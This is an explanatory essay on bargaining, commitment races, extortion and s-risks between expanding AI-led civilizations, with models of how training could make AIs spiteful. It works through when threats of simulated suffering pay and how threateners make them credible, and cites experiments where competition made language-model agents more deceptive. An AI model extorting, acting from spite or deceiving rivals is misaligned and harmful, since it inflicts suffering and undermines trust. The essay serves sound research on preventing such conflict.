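With costs of 15 each, no settlement is stable if A's chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when B does. An advantage for the defender widens the range of stable settlements. If A's chance is 0.5 when it attacks and 0.7 when B does, the range grows from 45–75 to 35–85. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, because even the leaders of 1914, who thought such advantages were huge, had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. First-strike advantages are more likely to make other problems worse by narrowing the range.

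Concessions can shift power, since a border galaxy is also a base for attacking the next one. Fearon's example on Earth is the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured in 1967. But a series of small concessions needn't lead to war. In a version of the model where war destroys a fraction d of the prize, Powell finds that a single concession has to change the probability of victory by at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. If war destroys 20% of the prize, the threshold is 25 percentage points. A single galaxy is unlikely to shift the probability that much for a civilization with thousands of them along the border, but the first foothold inside a disputed galaxy might.

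Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power, because deterring an attack forever uses up resources too. Suppose that two equal civilizations each give up a share g of their output to stay safe, for example by keeping their habitats scattered. A war would destroy a share d of everything and leave the winner with no need for defences. Each side then gets (1 − g)/2 from armed peace and an average of (1 − d)/2 from war, so war is better for both if d is smaller than g. This is a concern if dispersal is very wasteful. But most expanding civilizations would have several neighbours, so the winner would still need defences, and a decisive victory may be impossible anyway. Both sides would do better still by disarming together, if each could check that the other had done so.

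### Incompatible demands

Even if A and B know everything about each other and can make unbreakable promises, they still have to choose a split within the range. Each can hope for a larger share by committing to a demand first. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, they may end up at war. Clifton and colleagues call this miscoordination.

Suppose each side can be firm or flexible. If A is firm, it accepts no less than 70, and if B is firm, it concedes no more than 50. If only one side is firm, the other accepts its terms. If both are flexible, A gets 60, and if both are firm, they fight. Each side does better by being firm as long as it thinks the other is less than two thirds likely to be firm. So if each thinks the other is 50% likely to be firm, both will be firm and they will fight.

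*The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the pressure to commit early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel wins if the other sees it in time. Agents that care only about consequences give in to commitments they already know about, so each has a reason to commit before it learns much about the other. The outcome depends on the order in which they learn about each other's commitments, not on when they make them.

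In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then commit to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands. When they meet many years later, they discover that they have different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

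These standards often agree, and in the example with costs of 15 both give A a share of 60. But suppose that war would leave both sides with nothing, that A values every galaxy equally, and that the value B places on its share grows with the square root of the share's size. Nash's solution then gives A 67% of the frontier, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 62%. If A has bound itself to Nash's solution and B to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they go to war over 5% of the frontier.

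First contact is prone to this kind of accident because a civilization could have made its commitments a billion years before it met anyone. Kokotajlo considers the objection that an advanced AI would see the danger coming, and replies that the pressure to commit early leads an AI to do so before it has thought the matter through. But Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big. A civilization with no neighbours in sight seems to have plenty of time to think. It also has little to gain from a commitment that nobody can see, unless it expects others to predict its commitments by reasoning about what such a civilization would do.

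A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligence could avoid being influenced by the other side's commitments by making its own before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

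Civilizations may have less incentive to race to commit first if they can't see each other's commitments clearly. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other player observes the move with even slight noise. If B already expects A to be flexible, B will dismiss a faint sign of firmness as an error, so A gains nothing by being firm. Civilizations millions of light years apart would have good reason to doubt what they saw. But if they found ways to verify each other's commitments, they would restore the incentive to commit first.

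### Why better commitments don't solve this

Being able to make credible commitments would prevent the war in which A attacks because B can't promise it 50. But it wouldn't prevent wars over incompatible demands, and it can make them more likely. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes a 2008 result by Ellingsen and Miettinen in which the two sides can try to commit themselves only before talks begin, and the attempts sometimes fail. Under those conditions, it may be inevitable that both sides attempt aggressive commitments that are incompatible. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, both succeed and conflict follows in 25% of cases. If each succeeds 90% of the time, conflict follows in 81%.

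Light lag makes blind commitments hard to avoid. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes a scenario in which two AIs can each build a successor locked into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying what the other has built takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. On Earth the delay might be short, but between galaxies it would be millions of years.

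An AI might not promise to back down if the two sides' demands clash, because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, that promise would encourage the other to demand more. Clifton and colleagues suggest adding further rounds of bargaining that begin only if the commitments from the previous round are incompatible. Another remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, which makes failed bargaining less destructive without changing what either side demands. Both remedies have to be in place before the demands clash.

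A more destructive war doesn't reliably prevent these clashes either, although it helps with the other causes of conflict:

| Situation | War costs each side 15 | War costs each side 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A believes its chance is 0.8, B believes A's is 0.4 | No range | A's share can be 40 to 80 |
| A's chance will fall from 0.6 to 0.2 | A attacks | Peace is possible |
| B gambles on a low offer if it thinks A is less likely to be strong than | 57% | 33% |
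| Each side is firm (at 70 and 50) if it thinks the other is less likely to be firm than | 67% | 25% |
| Each side is firm (at 90 and 30) if it thinks the other is less likely to be firm than | Demands are outside the range | 75% |

The last two rows show why. If the demands stay the same, the prospect of a more destructive war makes both sides much more cautious. But it also lets each side make a more extreme demand that the other would still rather accept than fight. If A holds out for 90 and B won't concede more than 30, being firm is about as tempting as it was in the less destructive war, and a clash does far more damage. Incompatible demands may therefore be the most serious of these causes between mature civilizations, for which war would be very destructive.

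### What AI makes easier

AI-led civilizations would have ways to reach agreement that human states lack. Clifton and colleagues suggest that each AI could make copies of itself and let the other side inspect them. Such copies could also avoid much of the light lag in negotiations. If each side sent one to a meeting place halfway between two galaxies, the copies could negotiate at computer speed, and only the journeys would take millions of years. The civilizations that sent them would have to agree in advance to accept the results.

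Conditional disclosure could help prevent wars caused by hidden strength. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, two countries dispute some territory. One doesn't know whether the other's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is vulnerable to attack. The other country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find the vulnerable place. A strong country therefore refuses inspection, and war follows if its rival had thought it was probably weak. If the country could disclose its secrets only to a rival that had already committed to a fair settlement and to not exploiting the vulnerability, both could avoid the war. For civilizations, the copies could inspect and report only what the two sides needed to know to reach a settlement, such as A's chance of winning.

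DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium (a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own), provided that each player gets at least as much as the others could limit it to by punishing it. The proof assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure and that both sides start from the same beliefs about what the other might be hiding. It shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that the players will choose the same one.

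To deal with the problem of broken promises, the two sides could build a joint successor, an AI whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton and colleagues call this a "value handshake". If A and B handed their border forces over to it, B could no longer use its growing strength at the border to demand better terms. The joint successor wouldn't control the forces further back, but where defence has the advantage it might not need to, since it could hold the border galaxies against either side.

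Simpler conditional commitments can also lead to cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that a one-sided promise cannot lead to mutual cooperation in this game, but a promise to cooperate if the other player makes the same promise can. It also warns that players may have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that their ways of implementing commitments may be incompatible. Incompatibility would be an especially hard problem for two civilizations that designed their computers independently.

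### What distance makes harder

All of these methods require each side to check what the other shows it. An AI's source code might prove how the AI would act on a given set of facts, but not how many weapons its civilization has hidden in its galaxy. A civilization could even build an honest envoy and give it false memories. Clifton and colleagues recognize that whether a civilization has disclosed its real private information may be hard to verify.

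They also suggest that a far-future civilization's willingness to fight might depend on factors that are hard to compress, so that the only way to predict it would be to run computationally demanding simulations. An envoy small enough to send between galaxies might then be unable to represent its civilization accurately, and its information would be millions of years old when it arrived.

It may also be unclear who can sign a treaty. No capital can govern settlements millions of light years away, so a single border could involve many parties. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when everyone has to agree, a wasteful equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if commitments are reliable enough and there are few enough players. Majority voting removes the waste in that model, but independent civilizations would have nobody to enforce a vote. Many small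 agreements, each covering one galaxy and the settlements around it, might be easier to reach than one treaty for the whole frontier.

Civilizations could also avoid incompatible demands without much communication if one split stood out as the obvious choice. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points, conspicuous solutions that each side expects the other to choose. Schelling observed that an island makes a natural limit to a war because everyone can see where the water begins. Goldstein worries that humans and AI systems would lack such limits, partly because AI systems may have no territory of their own. Two expanding civilizations do have territory, and the empty space between galaxies is at least as conspicuous as a coastline. Before exchanging any messages, both could follow the obvious rule that each galaxy goes to whoever settled it first. That rule would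 give them much less guidance in a galaxy that both reached at about the same time.

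## How would threats and extortion work between civilizations, and what is at stake?

Suppose two civilizations have agreed on a border, and neither would gain by invading the other. One could still make a threat, a conditional promise to harm the other in order to obtain a concession. For example, it could demand ten of its neighbour's galaxies in return for not doing something the neighbour would hate. If the neighbour cared about suffering wherever it occurs, the threatener could run suffering minds on computers in its own territory, and the neighbour's defences against conquest would not stop this.

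In extortion, harm is useful to the threatener only as leverage, so a threatener will look for whatever hurts the victim most for the least effort. In a war over resources, by contrast, destruction is a by-product of trying to take something.

The line between extortion and trade is blurry. In both, one side makes a concession to get the other to change its plans. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann separates them by comparing each to a default, roughly what each side would have done if it were simply pursuing its own goals. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while extortion leaves the victim worse off. A civilization that offers to leave an empty galaxy alone in return for a concession is trading if it wanted the galaxy anyway, but extorting if it would settle there only to spite its neighbour. The neighbour may be unable to tell which motive it has. Fin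 Moorhouse and William MacAskill note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that no legal system on Earth has yet drawn the line in a way that rules out every destructive threat.

### What contact gives away

Before contact, a threatener can only guess what to threaten. In *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story by Scott Alexander, a newly built AI plans weapons that would ruin whatever an older, stronger AI values, and negotiates with a simulation of that rival before it has met anyone. A simulation based on so little information would probably be a poor guide to a real alien. Contact provides more information, because a civilization's messages, envoys and offers of trade all give clues to what it would make concessions to protect.

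A civilization that hid its values would lose the benefits of trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect enormous gains when groups want different things, for example if one wants star systems with rocky planets and another doesn't care which systems it gets. A civilization might try to reveal what it wants while hiding what it hates. But if it let the other side inspect a copy of its AI, as Clifton and colleagues suggest for verifying commitments, the inspection would probably reveal both.

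Some values leave an AI more open to threats than others. If an AI cares only about having paperclips, a threatener would have to get through its defences to destroy them. If an AI objects to suffering anywhere, any civilization with a computer could threaten it with simulated suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) raises this as a problem for a proposed safety measure, in which an AI falls back on a simple goal such as reducing suffering if its main goal proves faulty. Other AIs could then create suffering to control it.

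### When a threat pays

Suppose that a threatener demands resources worth 100 to both sides. The harm it threatens would cost the victim 400, and carrying it out would cost the threatener 20. If the victim yields with probability y, and the threatener always carries out the threat when the victim refuses, the threat pays when

100y − 20(1 − y) > 0

which means that y has to be more than one in six. With a demand D and a cost C, the threshold is C/(C + D).

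A victim that yields half the time loses 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 400 = 250 on average, and 200 of that comes from threats the threatener carries out. The threatener gains only 40.

Threats that take few resources to carry out can do the most damage, because they are worth making even if they usually fail. When threats succeed just often enough to be worth making, the threatener carries out about five for each one that succeeds. Its victims then suffer harm worth 20 times what it extracts.

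A threat can work even if the victim isn't certain that the threatener is serious. If refusing brings the harm with probability e, the expected loss from refusing is 400e, so a victim that considers only this one threat should pay whenever e is above 25%.

Retaliation makes extortion less attractive. If the victim is sure to retaliate, and doing so inflicts a loss of 80 on the threatener and 40 on itself, the threatener loses 100 in total by carrying out the threat, and the threshold rises from one in six to one in two. But the harm to the victim also rises, to 440. Baumann warns that a civilization preparing to retaliate may look as if it is preparing threats of its own, and that retaliation can escalate.

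### Why carry out a threat that has failed?

Once the victim has refused, the threatener loses 20 by carrying out the threat and gains nothing. If everyone knew that the threatener would then back down, no victim would give in. A threatener therefore needs a reason to follow through, or a way to commit itself in advance.

A threatener might commit itself to a threat by building machines that carry it out unless they receive proof of payment. This works if the victim yields. But the threatener may have misjudged the victim's resolve, or the victim may already have committed itself to refusing. In either case, the machines do the harm, although neither side wants them to. The second case is an example of the incompatible commitments that can also cause wars.

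Reputation can also be a reason to follow through. Suppose the threatener plans to make the same demand of ten other neighbours, and carrying out this threat makes each of them 2 percentage points more likely to yield. Each extra success gains the threatener 100 and avoids losing 20 on carrying out another threat, so the expected benefit is 24, which is more than the 20 it loses by following through now. Baumann expects reputation to count against threateners in most cases, because others become less willing to cooperate with them, but considers this far from clear. Between galaxies, light lag makes reputation spread very slowly.

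Clifton and colleagues warn that more credible commitments could raise the total losses from conflict. In the example, victims that see only a 20% chance of the threatener following through expect to lose 80 by refusing, so they refuse, and the threatener has no reason to threaten them. If it finds a way to make its threats fully credible, some victims will give in, and it will carry out its threats against the rest.

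### Does a policy of refusal work?

A common response to extortion is to never give in. Baumann mentions the public US policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists. If a threatener knows that the victim will always refuse, it can expect only to lose 20, so it has no reason to make the threat.

A policy of never giving in to threats deters threateners that know about it and respond to incentives. But a spiteful civilization might enjoy the harm it does. Another might have built its machines before it learned of the policy, or might think the policy is a bluff, since every potential victim benefits from claiming that it never gives in. A threatener might also attack a victim that is certain to refuse, to build a reputation with the others.

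The table gives the victim's average loss per potential threatener in the example, assuming that some threateners make their threat whatever the policy is and the others make it only if they would gain from it.

| Victim's policy | 5% ignore the policy | 25% ignore it | 50% ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Yields half the time | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Yields 16% of the time | 18 | 88 | 176 |
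| Never yields | 20 | 100 | 200 |

Refusing is better than always yielding if fewer than a quarter of potential threateners ignore the policy. In general, their share must be below D/H, where H is the harm. This comparison probably understates the case for refusal, because a victim known to yield can expect more threats and larger demands.

In theory, a victim can sometimes yield without losing any deterrence. One that yields 16% of the time, just below the threshold of one in six, deters the same threateners as one that never yields, and it sometimes escapes the harm from the others. It would have to yield less often to larger demands, and threateners would have to know the odds quite accurately. Yielding half the time is by far the worst policy, because the victim attracts every threatener and still suffers the harm in half of all cases.

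The condition also implies that civilizations that most hate the threatened outcome are the most vulnerable. If a civilization hates it so much that H is 10,000, refusing a demand for 100 is better only if fewer than 1% of threateners ignore the policy.

A threatener could respond to a victim's policy of refusal by committing to carry out its threats however firmly the victim refuses. Baumann finds no obvious solution to this contest, even when each side can read the other's source code. The threatener might make no threat because it foresees a refusal, or the victim might give in because it foresees that the threatener will follow through. A refusal policy is therefore a good defence if most threateners take it into account, but it can't guarantee safety.

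An AI also has reasons not to make threats. If it expects similar AIs to reason as it does, its decision to extort makes it more likely that others will extort it. Civilizations that don't know whether they will be threateners or victims share an interest in discouraging extortion, for instance by pledging to punish anyone who tries it. But each would rather leave the punishing to others, as witnesses to a first strike would.

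An expanding civilization faces a similar problem among its own settlements. If they all share the same values, a threat against those values hurts them all, and each would prefer that another give in to the threatener's demands. Baumann suggests that this might make extortion harder, but isn't confident. It might equally let a threatener target the settlements one at a time, particularly if they are too far apart to coordinate a response.

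### Threats across millions of light years

A threatener in Andromeda would wait at least 5 million years for a reply from the Milky Way. If a civilization adopts a refusal policy only after receiving its first threat, the policy therefore cannot deter other threats already on their way. News of the policy has to reach a threatener before it commits itself.

Distance also makes it hard to check whether a threatener has carried out its threat. A telescope in the Milky Way might detect the waste heat of a vast computer in Andromeda, but it couldn't show whether the computer was running suffering minds or doing something harmless. The threatener could save most of its 20 by lying about having carried out the threat. A victim that realizes this has less reason to give in, so it might be better off not sending an envoy who could check. The threatener can check compliance more easily if it demands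 something visible, such as withdrawal from a galaxy.

On Earth, a kidnapper can make a threat more convincing by carrying out part of it. Baumann points out that this doesn't work if the threatener can act only long after the conflict is over.

Light lag also makes threats hard to call off. Suppose the threatener has told settlements up to 10 million light years from its border to start causing harm on a fixed date. If the victim's acceptance reaches the border just after that date, the farthest settlements will continue for another 10 million years, until the order to stop arrives. The threatener could avoid this by waiting longer, but that would give the victim more time to prepare. Distance probably makes threats less common, because they are less believable, but it makes each failure worse.

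### Which loss would be largest?

Contact could bring three main kinds of loss: resources destroyed in war, resources tied up in defence, and suffering created deliberately as leverage. How these rank depends on how much weight one gives to suffering.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in the notes to *Convergence and Compromise*. Suppose that threateners use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats they can. If suffering and happiness weigh equally, the future is 2 percentage points less valuable than it could have been, one for the happiness nobody created and one for the suffering. If suffering weighs 100 times as much, the future as a whole is worse than nothing. In general, if a share x of resources goes to such threats and suffering weighs w times as much as happiness, the loss is

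x(1 + w)

The table compares this with a war that destroys 1% of resources and defences that permanently take up 10%. These shares are only for illustration, and the losses are percentages of the best possible future.

| Loss | Suffering and happiness weigh equally | Suffering weighs 100 times as much | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| War destroys 1% of resources | 1 | 1 | None directly |
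| Defence takes up 10% | 10 | 10 | None directly |
| Threateners use 1% to cause suffering | 2 | 101 | The entire loss |

If suffering and happiness are weighted equally, defence is the largest loss. That order is plausible for mature civilizations, since a border war puts only a thin layer of each at risk, while the need to keep habitats scattered could affect the whole of each civilization. With these shares, threats become the largest loss once suffering is weighted more than nine times as heavily as happiness.

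The table treats every galaxy as equally valuable. Someone who thinks a few good galaxies are nearly as good as a million would hardly mind the losses from war and defence. Someone with a strict person-affecting view would hardly mind them either, because on that view an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, explains that on such a view, nothing is lost when happy people never come to exist. Burning an uninhabited galaxy would then harm nobody who might have lived there. Many people with this view still think it is bad to create a miserable life, so deliberately created suffering is the main concern for them too.

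Extortion can also do damage even if no one carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that those with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to those who are willing.

The amount of suffering could be enormous even if it took up only a tiny share of a civilization's resources. Brian Tomasik points out in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. In little more than a minute, one millionth of a galaxy's energy output would match all the sunlight that has reached Earth since the first animals appeared over half a billion years ago. Energy is a crude measure of how many minds a civilization could run, but the gap is so large that a more careful measure would hardly change the conclusion.

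Conflict could cause suffering without any threats. Tomasik imagines rival AIs simulating huge numbers of possible battles to plan strategy. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain conscious minds, two civilizations could cause vast suffering while remaining at peace.

### Is contact a reason to stay at home?

Some writers on suffering risks conclude that humanity should be slow to settle space. Phil Torres argued in a 2018 article that independent civilizations in space would probably end up in catastrophic conflict. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a critical discussion of the article, Torres considers any delay desirable, "and the longer the delay, the better". *The Case Against The Stars*, a book written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, opposes irreversible settlement until people have reliable ways to prevent mass suffering. One of its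 premises is that waiting doesn't sacrifice comparable benefits.

That premise is sound for short delays. If a civilization expands at 80% of light speed and its borders end up 500 million light years from home, starting 1,000 years later reduces its final volume by only a few millionths. But a delay of 100 million years would let neighbours take a large share of the galaxies it would otherwise have claimed.

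Staying at home also wouldn't stop other civilizations from expanding. Tomasik puts the probability that human expansion would increase total suffering at about 70%, but also considers the case where aliens would otherwise settle the same region. Suppose that aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering there, and that humans would cause 0.5 if they kept control of their expansion and 1 if they lost it, with a 50% chance of each. Human expansion then causes 0.75 units on average, so it reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the region is above 75%.

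Tomasik thought such a high probability hard to defend. Under SIA, however, neighbours are nearly certain, so the comparison may favour expansion. But the comparison leaves out the effects of contact. If Earth's descendants expand and the resulting conflict with aliens adds more than 0.25 units of suffering, staying at home causes less suffering even if aliens are certain to take the region. Contact could also reduce suffering, since Tomasik thinks humans may be more compassionate than the average civilization and could persuade or pay others to treat minds better. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so these figures don't support a firm recommendation either way.

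### Are such scenarios too unlikely or too vague to count?

80,000 Hours' *S-risks* profile is sceptical. It accepts that the future may well contain more suffering than Earth has ever seen, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. Most agents seek happiness and avoid suffering, so they have reasons to prevent such outcomes.

Commenters on the forum post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* make a similar objection: extreme suffering is a small part of the space of possible outcomes, and hardly anyone is aiming for it. This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will fill the universe with suffering by accident, but a much weaker reason to doubt that extortion will lead to suffering, because a threatener chooses suffering when its victim hates it, even if no one wants it for its own sake. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide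 to reducing s-risks* makes this argument about conflicts between AIs, while accepting that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that the AIs would have reasons to avoid such conflicts.

Sotala and Gloor discuss a more hopeful argument from the researcher Carl Shulman. If a few civilizations use some of their resources to create as much happiness as possible, even a slight general preference for happiness over suffering could make the total positive. That would reassure a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and suffering with equal weight, but not anyone who thinks that happiness in one place can't make up for torture in another.

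The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, because writers define s-risks differently. Some require far more suffering than has existed on Earth, which threateners could cause with a tiny fraction of one galaxy's resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) requires an amount that is significant compared with the future suffering we should expect anyway. Other writers mean an outcome worse than extinction. By the formula above, threats would make the future that bad only if they used more than 1/(1 + w) of all resources, which is half if suffering and happiness weigh equally, but about 1% if suffering weighs 100 times as much. People who give very different probabilities for s-risks may therefore be talking about different events.

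Estimating the probabilities is harder than fixing the definitions. An estimate would have to include the chance that civilizations meet, that one of them makes a threat, that the threat involves suffering, and that it fails and the threatener follows through. There is no data on any of these. Unusually little research on threats is public, partly because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill explain, people worry that spreading knowledge of how threats work could make them more common.

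## Would misaligned AI civilizations be more prone to conflict than human-aligned ones?

Misaligned and human-aligned AIs can both misjudge a rival's strength or commit to incompatible demands. Their values matter because they affect the width of the bargaining range, and a narrow range makes such mistakes more likely to end in war. Clifton calls preferences that narrow the range "conflict-prone". Human values include some of these preferences, though it is natural to expect more of them in misaligned AIs.

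### How preferences narrow the range

In the earlier example, the frontier is worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. If both sides care only about their own resources, both would rather accept any split that gives A between 45 and 75 than fight.

Now make A spiteful, so that it dislikes each unit B holds half as much as it likes a unit of its own. A still loses 15 in a war, but B's loss of 15 is worth 7.5 to A. A therefore prefers war to any share below 55. If B is equally spiteful, it prefers war to leaving A more than 65. In general, if s_A and s_B are the weights that the two sides put on each other's losses,

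width of range = (c_A + c_B)(1 − s_A s_B) / [(1 + s_A)(1 + s_B)]

The range disappears when s_A × s_B reaches 1, for instance if each side dislikes the other's gains as much as it enjoys its own. If only A is spiteful, some range remains unless A wants only B's loss.

An unforgiving agent, in Clifton's sense, would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents that prefer different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to make one.

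A risk-seeking agent would rather gamble for the whole frontier than take a guaranteed share equal to what the gamble would win on average. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and can think of hardly any examples, except possibly Hitler. An agent with diminishing returns to resources gains less from each extra galaxy than from the one before, so it prefers the guaranteed share.

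The table compares these cases. Each side's loss from war is 15% of what the whole frontier is worth to it.

| Preferences | A accepts no less than | B leaves A no more than | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both value resources linearly, without spite | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| Both have diminishing returns (value grows with the square root of the share) | 20 | 94 | 74 |
| Only A is spiteful, with a weight of 0.5 | 55 | 75 | 20 |
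| Both are spiteful, with a weight of 0.5 | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| Both are mildly risk-seeking (value grows with the share to the power 1.5) | 59 | 60 | under 2 |
| Both are strongly risk-seeking (value grows with the square of the share) | 67 | 50 | None |
| A refuses anything below 80 | 80 | 75 | None |

*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a Florida State University lecture on Fearon's model, shows the same pattern for other odds and losses. A mild taste for risk leaves a narrow bargaining range, and a strong one eliminates it.

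Attitudes to risk have little effect when the disputed frontier is a tiny part of what each side owns. Suppose two civilizations each hold a million galaxies, dispute 100, and value their total holdings at the square root of the number of galaxies. Their aversion to risk then widens the range of settlements both prefer to fighting by only about a thousandth of a galaxy, because the curve is almost straight over such a small change. A taste for risk would have a similarly small effect if its curve were also smooth.

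Diminishing returns could still help keep the peace in another way. Fearon measures the losses from war relative to what a side could gain from winning. A civilization with nearly all the galaxies it wants gains little from one more, so even a small loss of life could outweigh that gain. This wouldn't apply to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, because it values its millionth galaxy as much as its first.

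Spite and refusal to settle don't weaken with size in this way, because they apply directly to the rival or to the terms of the deal. Clifton thinks the extreme versions, in which an agent loses nothing by fighting, are unlikely. Milder spite is a more realistic worry, and most of the research is about how an AI might acquire it.

### Can training select for spite?

Developers might create a spiteful AI by accident. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes four ways this could happen. Harming rivals may directly raise an AI's score, or a visible taste for harm may make rivals back down. An AI may also copy spite from the people it learns from. Finally, a useful habit such as punishing cheaters may turn into a taste for punishment. Suppose AIs in training cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. Since none of them betrays another,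 the punishment never happens, and training doesn't discourage such harshness.

Competition for rank is the simplest of these routes. If developers keep whichever of two AIs scores higher, an AI gains by giving up one point to destroy two of its rival's. With n competitors, each compared with the average of the others, giving up c points to destroy h points of one rival pays only when

h > c(n − 1)

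With 40 competitors, an AI benefits from harming a rival only if it destroys more than 39 of the rival's points for each point it gives up. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld argues that a larger field generally weakens the incentive for spite, but that the incentive can survive if only two contenders have a real chance of winning. Ranking can also reward gambling. If only the top places count, a strategy with a 10% chance of scoring 100 may do better than one that reliably scores 90 and finishes tenth. To address spite, Oesterheld proposes splitting the field in two, matching each competitor only against the other half, and ranking it only within its own half.

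Biologists have found a similar effect of the scale of competition. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) shows mathematically that local competition favours spite. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues tested this in a bacterium in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa* (2011) and found that spiteful strains did better under local than under global competition. This suggests that spite would do little for a civilization with a dozen neighbours, since harming one of them gives it no advantage over the other eleven. But such a civilization might still carry spite acquired in a much smaller contest on its home planet.

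Spite can also pay because a rival sees it and gives way. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, explain this with a game in which each player chooses a level of effort, a, and receives

a₁(κa₂ + m − a₁)

Here a₁ is its own effort, a₂ is the other's, m sets the size of the prize, and κ measures how the other's effort affects it. Evolution favours players that put a weight of κ/(2 − κ) on the other's payoff. The weight is positive (altruism) if effort helps the other player and negative (spite) if it hurts. With m = 12 and κ = −1, the favoured weight is −1/3, and the payoffs are:

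| | Payoff to the first player | Payoff to the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 16 | 16 |
| First spiteful, second selfish | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| Both spiteful | 13.5 | 13.5 |

A spiteful player gains against a selfish one because the selfish player sees that its opponent is tougher and reduces its effort from 4 to 3.6. Spite therefore spreads, and once everyone is spiteful, they all do worse than when everyone was selfish. Selfishness can't spread again, because a selfish player would get a payoff of 13.0 against a spiteful opponent, while a spiteful player gets 13.5.

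The result holds only if players can see each other's preferences. *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (Possajennikov, 1999) found that when preferences are hidden, only selfish ones are stable. This complicates the case for transparency between AIs, because inspecting each other's source code can make their promises credible but can also make spite advantageous. *The Evolution of Spite, Recognition, and Morality* (Forber and Smead, 2016) likewise found that the ability to recognise others' dispositions can support both altruism and spite.

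DiGiovanni and colleagues also point out that a player could commit to a high level of effort without being spiteful. If thinking uses up resources, evolution in a single game favours a fixed rule over a preference, but the rule is to make the effort that two selfish players would choose, which is 4 in the example. An agent that plays many games would need a separate rule for each. When extra rules use enough resources, evolution in their simulations favours one general preference, which can again be altruism or spite. Developers who train an AI in many environments may create similar pressure, and the mix of environments would then strongly affect which preference develops.

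Present systems show hints of this. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reviews experiments in which competition made language-model agents more deceptive, and *neuralFOMO* (2025) finds that some models give weight to beating a peer as well as to their own score. It is unknown how much any of this would affect the final goals of a far more advanced AI.

### Is an accidental goal likely to be a hostile one?

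Misaligned AI seems more prone to conflict than human-aligned AI, partly because nobody chose its goals. If its developers failed to notice that it wanted the wrong things, they may also have failed to notice that it never backs down. Its goals may also be linear in resources, in which case it would want every border galaxy. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) lists diminishing returns to resources and an absence of spite among the traits to hope for in a misaligned AI.

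But most mistaken goals would not be spiteful. An AI that wants paperclips does not care whether its neighbour achieves its own goals. To be spiteful, it would have to work out what others want and care about denying it to them, and training would have to go wrong in a rather specific way to produce that. Without heavy competition in training, indifference seems much more likely. An indifferent AI with linear goals has the ordinary range of 45 to 75 and will settle if it can.

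A human-aligned AI could also have linear goals. If its makers wanted as many happy lives as possible, it would value its millionth galaxy as much as its first.

### What human values bring to the border

Human values come from a history of competition between groups, and hostility to outsiders may be part of the result. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates 20 groups of 26 early humans, in which individuals could make sacrifices for their group, be hostile to other groups, or both. Neither trait could survive alone, since each put people who had it at a disadvantage within their group. The traits spread together because groups with more members willing to fight for the group won wars and resettled the losers' land. This required only 3.6% of the population to die in war each generation, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles take from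 ethnographic and archaeological evidence. The simulation shows only that loyalty and hostility could have evolved together.

A taste for revenge is even more widespread. Macé and colleagues cite evidence that people punish others in laboratory games even when they know they will never meet them again, so deterrence can't be the reason. People also tend to see negotiations as more zero-sum than they are. An AI that learned from human behaviour could mistake this error for spite and adopt spite as a value. But few humans wish to harm everyone regardless of what they have done.

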